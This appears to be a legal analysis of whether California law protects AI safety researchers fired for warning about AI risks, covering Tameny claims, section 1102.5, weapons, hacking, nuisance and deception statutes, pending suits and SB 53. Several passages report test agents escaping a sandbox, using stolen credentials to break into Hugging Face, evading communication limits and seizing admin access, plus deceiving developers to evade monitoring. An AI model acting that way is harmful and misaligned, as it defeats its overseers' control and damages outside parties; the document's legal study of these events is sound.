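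It makes no difference whether the manager already knows what the employee reports. The decision in the dean's case had excluded reports of known facts, but the California Supreme Court later ruled that they can be protected. According to the law firm Ottinger Law, the court was concerned that otherwise only the first of several employees to report the same hazard would have protection. Perkins Coie (2023), another law firm, advises employers to have procedures for investigating suspected violations even when they already know about them. The court's ruling helps safety staff whose managers have read the same test results.

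### Naming the law

The employee does not have to cite a law when making the report. The California Supreme Court rejected Ralee's objection that Green had never told the company it was breaking federal law. It held that he gave adequate notice by saying that the company was shipping defective parts for passenger aircraft. His lawyers did need to cite the regulation in court.

The employee's report must still "reasonably alert" the employer to the nature of the problem and the need to correct it, a standard the California Court of Appeal quoted from an earlier decision in Ferrick's case. Ferrick had said that her supervisor had no licence, but not that he drove the golf cart dangerously, so she had not reported a workplace hazard. An AI researcher who writes only that a planned evaluation "makes me uncomfortable" has a similar difficulty, because the complaint doesn't identify what is wrong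 with the evaluation.

Asking whether something is legal may not count as a report either. In the dean's case, the California Court of Appeal approved an instruction that efforts to find out whether a practice breaks the law are not disclosures. A researcher who asks the legal department "Are we allowed to do this?" would be safer if they also said what the company is about to do and why it may be illegal.

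However, section 1102.5 now also forbids employers from retaliating because they believe an employee may make a report. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) describes a 2004 case under California's workplace safety law in which the court held it unlawful to fire a woman for fear that she would report violations, although she had reported none. A company could face the same argument under section 1102.5 if it fires a researcher for asking an awkward legal question because it expects a complaint to follow.

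### Is a warning about future harm a report of a violation?

An employee does not have to wait for anyone to get hurt if the law already forbids the dangerous conduct. Green's claim did not depend on an aircraft crashing. In *Hentzel v. Singer Co.*, a 1982 case that *Collier* discusses, an employee protested that colleagues' smoking made his workplace hazardous. California law required employers to provide a safe workplace, so a hazard could break the law even if no one had fallen ill.

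The claim may also rest on a violation that is about to happen. SpecPro argued that nobody could break the environmental law until the Army signed the assessment, and that it had fired Killgore before the document was finished. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because it would let an employer escape liability by firing the whistleblower before completing the illegal act. The same reasoning should apply to an AI researcher who objects on Friday to an illegal test planned for Monday.

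The company's best reply is that staff discuss many plans that nobody carries out. The California Court of Appeal quoted a federal decision that said a whistleblower's complaint can rest on an imminent violation but not on "any mere thought, suggestion, or discussion" of possibly illegal action. Open discussion may prevent a violation. A manager's order to run a test is therefore much better evidence than an idea on a whiteboard, though the federal court said each case depends on its facts.

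Many warnings about AI concern harm that might occur even if the company obeys every law. The best argument for protecting a researcher who gives such a warning is a passage in *Foley*, quoted in *Collier*, that says the tort protects employees who disclose "illegal, unethical, or unsafe practices". If "unsafe" covers any practices that "illegal" does not, the tort should sometimes protect an employee who warns about a lawful danger.

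The company has the stronger argument. The passage cites only the smoking case, in which a statute required a safe workplace, and the tethering requirement came four years after *Foley*. A forecast that next year's model could help someone build a weapon is probably not a report of a violation, however good the evidence, unless a law already restricts what the company is doing.

### Disagreements over how much testing is enough

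Safety staff often object that a company is releasing a model too soon. Killgore similarly objected to a deadline. The Army wanted the assessment in three months, but he and his colleagues said such work often took nine to eighteen. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that concern about meeting a deadline is not protected by itself. But Killgore had also complained that the team could not visit the site or obtain environmental reports on its history, and that the assessment would unlawfully omit the earlier flights. In that context, his objection to the deadline was part of a complaint about legality.

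An AI company can argue that every release requires a judgment about when to stop testing, and that no amount of testing removes all risk. If the law protected every employee who wanted another month of testing, managers could hardly overrule their testers, let alone dismiss one with poor judgment. The researcher can answer that cutting a test short sometimes leaves a document false or incomplete when the law requires it to be accurate.

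In the dean's case, the California Court of Appeal distinguished between believing that a policy is unwise and reasonably believing that it is unlawful. Section 1102.5 protects a report based on the second belief, even if the policy's legality is debatable. Legal experts at the trial disagreed about whether the college had to turn away students who owed it money, but their disagreement did not make the dean's objection a mere policy dispute.

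Objecting that two weeks of testing is not enough is therefore a weak basis for a claim. Without a rule about what the testing must cover, a court has little basis for treating a complaint about its length as a complaint about legality. Killgore could point to federal regulations that required the assessment to consider the effects of past actions along with those of the new plan. An employee would also have a much stronger claim if they objected that the company was about to certify that it ran a test it had skipped, provided that a law requires the certificate to be true.

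### When raising concerns is the job

A company may object that it hired the researcher to raise concerns. It could cite *Foley* and also argue that any dismissal of a tester who files weekly reports would look like retaliation, because the tester will always have filed one shortly before being fired. Federal courts once accepted a version of the job-duties objection for government workers, holding that the federal whistleblower law did not protect employees who reported wrongdoing through normal channels as part of their assigned duties. They reasoned that Congress had meant to protect people who did more than their jobs required.

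California has rejected that rule. In the dean's case, the state's Court of Appeal held that a judge could not tell jurors that reports made in the normal course of duties are never protected. It relied partly on an earlier case about a state university employee who was "simply doing her job" when she uncovered misuse of state property. The legislature then settled the point for section 1102.5 by protecting reports "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". The Ninth Circuit applied that language to Killgore.

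The tort cases support the same view. Green's job was to find defective parts, and his claim still went forward. In *General Dynamics Corporation v. Superior Court* (1994), the California Supreme Court let in-house lawyers sue in some circumstances, although giving legal warnings is a large part of their work. New York's highest court, however, ruled against a compliance officer. In California, the company's argument matters mainly to causation, because a jury may doubt that a manager who had tolerated 50 routine reports fired the researcher over the next one.

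### One researcher, two warnings

Suppose a California AI company fires a safety researcher the day after the researcher tells a manager, "This model is too dangerous to train further." A wrongful discharge claim does not require the researcher to have cited a statute, proved the danger or gone to the government, and it does not matter that assessing danger was the researcher's job.

The claim would still probably fail, because the warning does not describe any unlawful conduct by the company. Green described conduct that federal regulations addressed when he spoke of defective parts. This researcher's lawyer would have to find a law that further training would violate, and show that the researcher had reason to suspect a violation at the time. Otherwise the company will call the remark a disagreement over policy and could win on a demurrer.

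Suppose the researcher instead says, "This test will break into other people's computers." The manager has ordered the test for Monday, and the plan lists the addresses of outside businesses that, as far as the researcher knows, have not agreed to take part. This warning identifies the conduct and the victims. Breaking into computers without permission is a crime, so the manager should understand the legal problem even if the researcher cites no law, and the researcher can raise it before the test runs.

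Even if the businesses had given permission, the report could still be protected, because the researcher had good reason to think they had not. A refusal to run the test would be less secure under section 1102.5, because the judge would ask whether the test would actually have broken the law. The researcher would therefore be safer explaining the suspicion to the manager as well as refusing.

The researcher might give both warnings in the same email. The company could then say it fired the researcher for opposing further training, which it was probably free to do. A jury would have to decide whether the warning about the computers was a substantial motivating reason for the firing.

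## Which general laws could support an objection to catastrophic AI risk?

A law does not have to mention AI to support a Tameny claim. Antitrust law protected Gordon Tameny without specifically addressing the Bakersfield service stations in his case. The California Attorney General made a similar point in 2025 when announcing advisories for businesses that develop, sell or use AI, saying that they must obey the state's existing laws however fast the technology develops.

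The laws that could support an objection depend on the risk the employee fears. Some safety staff worry about misuse, in which a person uses a model to help build a weapon or attack a network. Others worry about loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's instructions. General laws offer the least support for the gravest warnings, which concern human extinction.

Most statutes an employee might cite meet the four requirements from Joan Stevenson's case fairly easily, because legislatures passed them years ago to protect the public from serious harm. Showing that the company came close to breaking one is usually harder.

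### Helping someone build a weapon

Section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to "teach or demonstrate" how to build or use a weapon of mass destruction, an explosive or a destructive device, or to spread such information. A recipe for a bomb similar to the one used in Oklahoma City appeared on the internet within hours of the 1995 bombing, and Congress eventually responded with this law. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the section applies to companies as well as individuals and clearly seems to cover distribution over the internet. The maximum prison term is 20 years, and a court can fine an organization up to $500,000.

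On those words alone, a developer would be in serious legal trouble if its chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent. But the section also requires that whoever gives the information either intend that someone use it for a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to. A version that the Senate approved in 1995 would have covered anyone who knew that the information "will be used" for a crime. A company with hundreds of millions of users might well know that some of them will use its chatbot's information that way. To meet the knowledge requirement in the version Congress passed, the company must know what a particular recipient is planning.

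The First Amendment makes courts unlikely to read the section any more broadly. The US Supreme Court lets the government punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to cause imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. According to the Congressional Research Service, later decisions suggest the government has more flexibility when a speaker instructs particular individuals in how to commit a specific offence. Publishing dangerous knowledge to the general public is much better protected.

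A researcher who warned that a model "will tell anyone how to make a bomb" would therefore not have described a violation. The case would be different if the researcher reported that a user had told the chatbot about a planned attack, that the chatbot was still answering the user's questions about explosives, and that the company had left the account open. That report would identify a recipient with a known intention. It is unsettled whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed, but the report would inform a manager, whose knowledge normally counts as the company's. The policy would pass the Stevenson test. Congress enacted the statute in 1999 to prevent violence against the public, and its long prison term suggests that the policy is fundamental.

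Section 175, the US Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), sets a maximum sentence of life for anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon", or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organization to do so. A model that gives good advice about viruses is not a biological agent, so an employee relying on this law would have to suspect that the company was knowingly helping someone else's weapons programme, and few AI researchers will be in that position.

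A lesser offence in the same section is a more realistic basis for a claim. It is a crime to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that is not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose. An AI company might commission laboratory experiments to test whether its model's instructions work. A researcher who told a manager that the laboratory was keeping far more toxin than the experiments needed would be reporting a suspected crime. If the researcher were fired for that, the claim would resemble the one Richard Green brought after complaining about defective aircraft parts.

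The employee's lawyer might also cite the purpose Congress stated when it passed the law in 1990, which was partly to protect the country from "the threat of biological terrorism". A model that makes such terrorism easier plainly works against that purpose. But Justice Baxter doubted in Green's case that a broad statement of purpose was enough, and the company would certainly quote Congress's further statement that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research or development.

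The last of the weapons laws, section 2332a, is the least useful. Under the US Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it applies to a person who "uses, threatens, or attempts or conspires to use" a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority. The definition covers bombs and other destructive devices, and weapons that involve toxic chemicals, biological agents or dangerous radiation. It does not include AI models or cyberattacks, even a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity. An employee could rely on this section after reporting that someone was planning an attack with one of the listed weapons, but not after reporting only a fear that a future model might make such attacks more likely.

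### Break-ins by AI agents

The law on computer intrusion fits the worries of AI safety staff much better, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said they had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

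The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that during experiments OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards that it includes in its released models. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary on a later lawsuit, adds that the agents had found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent this.

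Hacking is a crime under both federal and California law. Section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. The law also covers attempts and conspiracies, and penalties range from a year or less in prison for simple trespass to life if intentional damage causes a death, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 502 of the California Penal Code covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer or network, so a company could violate it without doing the hacking itself.

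Both laws easily pass the Stevenson test. They have existed since the 1980s, carry criminal penalties and protect everyone who uses a computer. California's legislature stated in section 502 that protecting computers and data is vital to people's privacy and to the well-being of businesses and government agencies.

The mental requirement is again the obstacle. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a company that accidentally loses control of its software has not obviously accessed anything "intentionally" or "knowingly". An AI agent is not a legal person, and courts have hardly begun to consider whose intention counts when software breaks into a system without being told to. The strength of an employee's claim may therefore depend on when the employee spoke.

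Before any agent escapes, a researcher might warn a manager that the sandbox has a hole in it. That warning predicts an accident, and carelessness is not enough for the two offences just described. Once agents are out, the researcher might report that they are using another company's servers at that moment. A manager who then lets the test continue does so knowingly, and a researcher fired for that report would have about as strong a claim as anyone in AI safety is likely to get. Most cases will be somewhere in between. If agents escaped last month and the company plans to run the same test in the same sandbox, the next escape will look less like an accident. The researcher could argue that a company that expects a break-in and goes ahead has caused it knowingly. The company would reply that expecting a risk is different from knowing a result, and that Linda Ferrick lost most of her claim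 against Santa Clara University because the facts she reported did not match the crimes she named.

The victim's identity matters too. Bonta's complaint also describes agents that attacked OpenAI's own internal systems and obtained administrator-level access. An employee who reported only that incident would have the same problem as Daniel Foley, because the victim was the employer. The employee would do better to explain how the agents could use that access to reach outsiders.

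Intrusion law can also apply when a customer misuses the model. If a researcher reports that a customer is using it to break into hospital computers, and the company knowingly keeps helping because the customer pays well, the company may be aiding the crime. As with bomb-making, a general fear that hackers will use the product is too vague to support a claim.

### Dangers at work and concealed dangers

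California's workplace safety laws strongly protect a narrow kind of objection. Section 6400 of the Labor Code requires employers to provide a workplace that is "safe and healthful for the employees therein". Section 6310 forbids them to fire someone for complaining about unsafe conditions, whether to the employer or to the government. The employee must believe in good faith that the conditions are unsafe, but does not have to prove a violation. The same body of law helped the employee who protested about his colleagues' smoking in *Hentzel v. Singer Co.*, so it plainly counts as fundamental public policy.

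The words "employees therein" limit the law to the safety of the employer's own staff. A model that helps a stranger release a virus in another city does not make the office unsafe. An employee might answer that a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the staff too, but a court would almost certainly reject that argument, because it would make any threat to the world a workplace hazard. A researcher could, however, rely on section 6310 after complaining about physical dangers at work, such as a model controlling laboratory robots with people nearby or staff handling toxins without proper equipment.

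Section 387 of the Penal Code looks more promising at first. Under it, a company or responsible manager commits a crime by failing to report a known "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice. They must inform the state's Division of Occupational Safety and Health and warn affected employees within 15 days, or immediately if the danger poses an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. The law defines products to include intangible goods and services, which should cover an AI model, and the managers who can be guilty include those in charge of research or testing. A corporation faces a fine of up to $1 million.

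A policy against hiding deadly dangers would satisfy the Stevenson test. The employee must have objected that the company knew about such a danger and was hiding it from the authorities. The danger must also fall under the regulatory authority of an agency listed in the section. The list includes the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but no agency for AI. A fault in software that controls an insulin pump could qualify, but a fault in the same company's general-purpose chatbot probably would not.

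Two other parts of the definition are hard to meet for someone who fears extinction. Ordinary or foreseeable use of the product must create a "substantial probability" of death, great bodily harm or a similarly dangerous exposure, and the danger must not be readily apparent to the people exposed. As evidence of probability, an Anthropic employee could cite the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites his 2025 estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". But the more often executives announce such numbers, the harder it becomes to call the danger concealed. Section 387 is better suited to a specific test result that management has hidden.

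### Sources with little or doubtful force

A researcher may think their company is careless even if it has broken none of these laws. Negligence law is mostly made by judges, so the tethering requirement would normally rule it out as the basis for a claim. But California also has a very old statute, section 1714 of its Civil Code, that imposes a general duty of care and makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". An employee could therefore cite that statute.

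Section 1714 is still a doubtful source. If a general duty of care were enough, every employee who thought the employer careless would have a claim, and the tethering requirement would exclude almost nothing. The section mainly determines who pays after someone gets hurt, not how many weeks a company must test a model or whether it may build the model at all. A court that refused to find a prohibition in the Education Code in the case of James Carter, the basketball coach, is unlikely to find one here.

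Foreign law can be more specific. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. But when the California Supreme Court accepted a federal regulation in Green's case, it reasoned that employers must know the fundamental policies of the state and the nation, and that reasoning does not obviously extend to European law. Section 1102.5 also covers only violations of state and federal statutes and of local, state and federal rules. An engineer in San Francisco fired for insisting on compliance with the AI Act would therefore also need an American law to support the claim.

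Executive orders fail the first Stevenson requirement because a president or governor issues them without a legislative vote, and they may not last long enough to meet the third. President Biden signed an order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. A researcher fired that February for insisting on those reports would have relied on a policy that no longer existed. The order did invoke a statute, the Defense Production Act, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting requirement permanent. A final regulation might have given AI staff something close to the aviation rule in Green's case, but the department had not completed it when Trump revoked the order.

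Companies' voluntary commitments have even less force. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. No statute required the promise or set a penalty for breaking it, so for a Tameny claim it has the same status as the internal rules that James Turner accused his employer, a brewery, of ignoring. A safety policy required by statute, such as the one SB 53 requires of large developers, has a different status. A voluntary promise can still matter if the company keeps telling the public that it is keeping the promise.

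### False statements about safety

Federal and state law both forbid businesses to mislead their customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. California's main statute is the Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" as well as misleading advertising.

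Some of the statute's three adjectives are more useful to an employee than others. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, so an employee who relies on that word still has to identify the other law. "Unfair" is broad enough to cover reckless AI development, but a company could fairly object that such a broad word gave it no notice of what was forbidden. "Fraudulent" is the most useful, because a practice can be fraudulent under this statute if members of the public are likely to be deceived, even if no one meant to deceive them.

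Suppose a company tells customers that it monitors every experimental model around the clock. A researcher finds that nobody monitors them on weekends and tells a manager that the statement is false. If the company fires the researcher for this, the source of public policy for the claim is the law against deception, and the company's promise is only evidence of what it told people. The researcher does not have to persuade a judge that unmonitored AI is dangerous or that any law requires monitoring.

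Consumer law of this kind is well established and serves the public. The company's best argument would be that a policy against exaggerated marketing fails the fourth Stevenson requirement because it is not fundamental. This argument has some force when a company describes its chatbot as delightful, but much less when customers rely on the statement to decide whether a product could endanger them. In Green's case, the California Supreme Court was willing to treat false assurances about safety as a serious matter.

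A researcher worried about the largest risks may get considerable help from a deception statute when objecting to public claims that the company can contain a system, but no help when objecting to building the system at all. The statute gives a company a reason to stop making reassuring claims, and a company that openly admits it might destroy the world has not deceived anyone on that point.

### Is dangerous AI a public nuisance?

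Nuisance law began with problems such as smoke, stench and blocked roads. Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything "injurious to health" or that obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with the enjoyment of life or property. Section 3480 makes a nuisance public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons". These definitions date from 1872, but courts have since applied them to modern products. In 2017, the California Court of Appeal upheld liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous.

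Of the general laws, public nuisance law comes closest to what many AI researchers mean when they object. The employee would need to have complained that the company's work was exposing the public to serious harm, and a warning about loss of control is such a complaint. The statutory definitions are old and expressly protect the public, and maintaining a public nuisance is a misdemeanor, so the Stevenson test is not a major obstacle on paper.

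An employer reading the nuisance statutes cannot tell which AI experiments they forbid, and the same problem defeated Carter. California courts ask whether an activity's interference with the public is both substantial and unreasonable, which means weighing its harm against its usefulness, and they normally do this one activity at a time. Until a court has applied the test to AI, a company can argue that its researcher was offering an opinion about social policy. This argument is weaker when the danger has already materialised, as it did at Hugging Face, and stronger when the researcher is talking about a model that nobody has built yet.

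### Two lawsuits against AI developers

Two suits filed in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026 may show how far these laws reach. The plaintiffs in both ask a judge to decide whether dangerous AI development is already illegal in California. Neither is an employment case, but a fired researcher who has no AI statute to rely on has to answer the same question.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code provision that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI deceived customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when it was breaking its own internal policies and continuing its experiments despite evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. According to Boone, the nuisance theory is that the company's practices could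 endanger the public and critical infrastructure.

The Hugging Face break-in is central to the California Attorney General's complaint, but Bonta treats it as part of a pattern. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that similar attacks reached foreign government databases holding health information. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. To show the urgency of the problem, he quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

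Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI answered that he was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising misbehaviour by agents. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a summary of press reports, cites the BBC as saying that this is apparently the first suit by a US state over the incident. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta explained his reasons for suing in his newsletter on November 22. The case is only weeks old, and his claims remain allegations.

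The nonprofits sued four days before Bonta, and they ask for much more. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI named five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. According to Hetzscholdt, they also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI without human control.

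The nonprofits suing frontier AI developers base their case on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack third parties or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance.

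Some of these five practices are closer to existing law than others. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers clearly relates to the intrusion statutes, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies give examples, such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. No statute discussed so far forbids developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits' case against it relies mainly on the vaguer ideas of unfairness and nuisance, and on the developers' own warnings. They quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and a statement in Anthropic's securities filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

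Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of safety failures substantial but the proposed ban hard to justify, partly because the nonprofits tend to treat a company's incomplete understanding of its models as an inability to control them. Aircraft and medicines also behave unpredictably at times, and the law manages their risks without prohibiting them. This criticism of the ban seems right, though regulators approve aircraft and medicines before they are used. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits are private parties and can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, so the companies may try to end the case without any ruling on AI. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission, so the nonprofits may still be able to sue.

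As of November 13, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. The same report mentions a separate suit over an alleged illegal agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division to slow AI development. A researcher who urges an employer to agree on a pause with its competitors may therefore hear that antitrust law, which protected Tameny, would prohibit the agreement.

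### What a ruling would change for a fired employee

If Bonta wins, a researcher later fired for objecting to poorly contained tests will have a much easier argument. A company could no longer say that nuisance and deception law have nothing to do with AI experiments, and the ruling would help show that the researcher's suspicion was reasonable. Because the statutes are old, someone fired before the ruling could argue that the policy had existed all along and the court merely applied it. The company would answer that nobody could have known this at the time.

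A California superior court's ruling would not bind other judges, however, so a lasting change in the law would require a published decision on appeal, which could take years. A settlement would produce no ruling on the law.

An order against the companies could help a fired researcher more than the opinion explaining it. Suppose a judge ordered OpenAI not to run experimental agents without a person monitoring them. Wilfully disobeying a court order is a crime in California, so an OpenAI researcher who reported an unmonitored test would have a source of public policy as specific as the staffing ratios in Jennifer Scott's preschool case. A researcher at another company would not, because the order would bind only OpenAI.

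Employees could still have a claim if Bonta or the nonprofits lost. A judge could dismiss the nonprofits' case because they had lost no money, or refuse to freeze AI development because a freeze was too drastic, without deciding that the companies' conduct was lawful. An employee needs only a reasonable suspicion that the conduct was unlawful, so even a ruling that it was lawful would not necessarily defeat someone who had objected before the ruling. But if an appeal court held that nuisance law does not cover AI testing, a later objection based on that law would be very hard to defend.

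Neither suit would determine why a company fired anyone. Bonta can quote worried employees in his complaint without showing that any of them was punished for speaking, so a fired researcher would still have to prove the employer's motive.

The table below ranks the sources by how much they are likely to help AI safety staff overall. The ratings are judgments about how well each law fits the objection, because courts have not yet tested most of these arguments.

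| Rank | Source | Misuse | Loss of control | Extinction-level worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer intrusion law (18 U.S.C. 1030; Penal Code 502) | Fair, if the company knows that a particular user is hacking with its model | Strong once agents are in outsiders' computers and the company knows; weaker before that | Weak, because the law covers the break-in and not what might follow |
| 2 | Deception and unfair competition law | Good, if the company misstates its safeguards | Good, if it misstates its containment or monitoring | Weak, especially where executives publicise the risk |
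| 3 | Public nuisance | Uncertain | Fair after actual incidents; Bonta's suit will test it | Weak but arguable; the nonprofits' suit will test it |
| 4 | Federal weapons law (18 U.S.C. 842(p), 175, 2332a) | Good, but only if the company knows of a particular plan or is holding dangerous material | Poor | Poor |
| 5 | Workplace safety law (Labor Code 6310, 6400) | Poor, except for hazards to laboratory staff | Fair, if the system could physically injure staff | Poor |
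| 6 | Concealed dangers (Penal Code 387) | Poor, unless a listed agency regulates the product | Fair for AI in products such as medical devices | Poor |
| 7 | General duty of care (Civil Code 1714) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| 8 | Foreign law, executive orders and voluntary commitments | Very weak alone | Very weak alone | Very weak alone |

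## Does California's frontier AI law supply the missing policy?

The general laws are little help to an employee who warns about a grave danger that breaks no law. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, fills part of that gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Act requires developers to publish how they manage the largest risks and to report certain accidents, and it protects some employees who speak up. It does not forbid a company to build a dangerous model.

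*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. A fired employee will therefore find many duties to disclose information and tell the truth in the Act, but no fixed standard for how safe a model must be.

### Whom and what the Act covers

Who can use the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depends mostly on its definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

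Few companies met these tests at first. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count predates most of the leading models now in use.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

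1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

If a model helped 50 separate attackers kill 20 people each, the 1,000 deaths would fall outside the definition because no single incident killed more than 50. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count either, however large. The Act also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

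A "critical safety incident" is one of four events:

1. someone without authority gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results; or
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

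Only the fourth can happen before anyone is harmed. The Act's whistleblower sections define the first slightly more broadly, to also include property damage.

The difference affects who is a covered employee, which the Act defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Stolen weights can easily cause a loss of property, so LawAI thinks the phrase could cover everyone who works on information security. The phrase could also cover only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI leans towards the wider reading and expects the definition to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but the courts may have to decide.

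The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 triggered none of the Act's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Act's definitions count loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, which a data breach normally does not. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, calls the omission a mistake in Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the Act to models still in training or testing. Under the text signed in 2025, an engineer fired for reporting that agents had escaped would do better to rely on the hacking laws.

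### Duties a developer can break

Five of the Act's duties could serve as policy sources.

| Duty | Who owes it | Timing and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; the company must publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarize their risk assessments | Before or at release |
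| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers; for large ones, also statements about following the framework | Does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith |

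The Act requires a large AI developer to follow its own safety framework, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a breach of California law. James Turner could not sue the brewery he worked for over its failure to follow its internal rules, because no law required it to follow them. AI developers still choose what to promise. Their frameworks must describe their approach to matters such as testing thresholds, outside assessments and the security of model weights, but the Act doesn't require a particular result for any of them. If a developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", its staff will have little basis for reporting a breach.

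The rule against false statements avoids that problem. An employee who relies on it also does not have to argue that ordinary marketing law expresses a fundamental policy, because the rule deals only with catastrophic risk and its management.

A large developer that breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. An employee with a Tameny claim seeks damages for losing a job, not that penalty. A company might still argue that employees have no right to enforce the Act, but the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Richard Green's case, where Congress had given employees no right to sue under the aviation rules.

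### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

SB 53 also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. The main one, section 1107.1, forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing certain information. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the Act or that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground applies even if the developer has broken no law.

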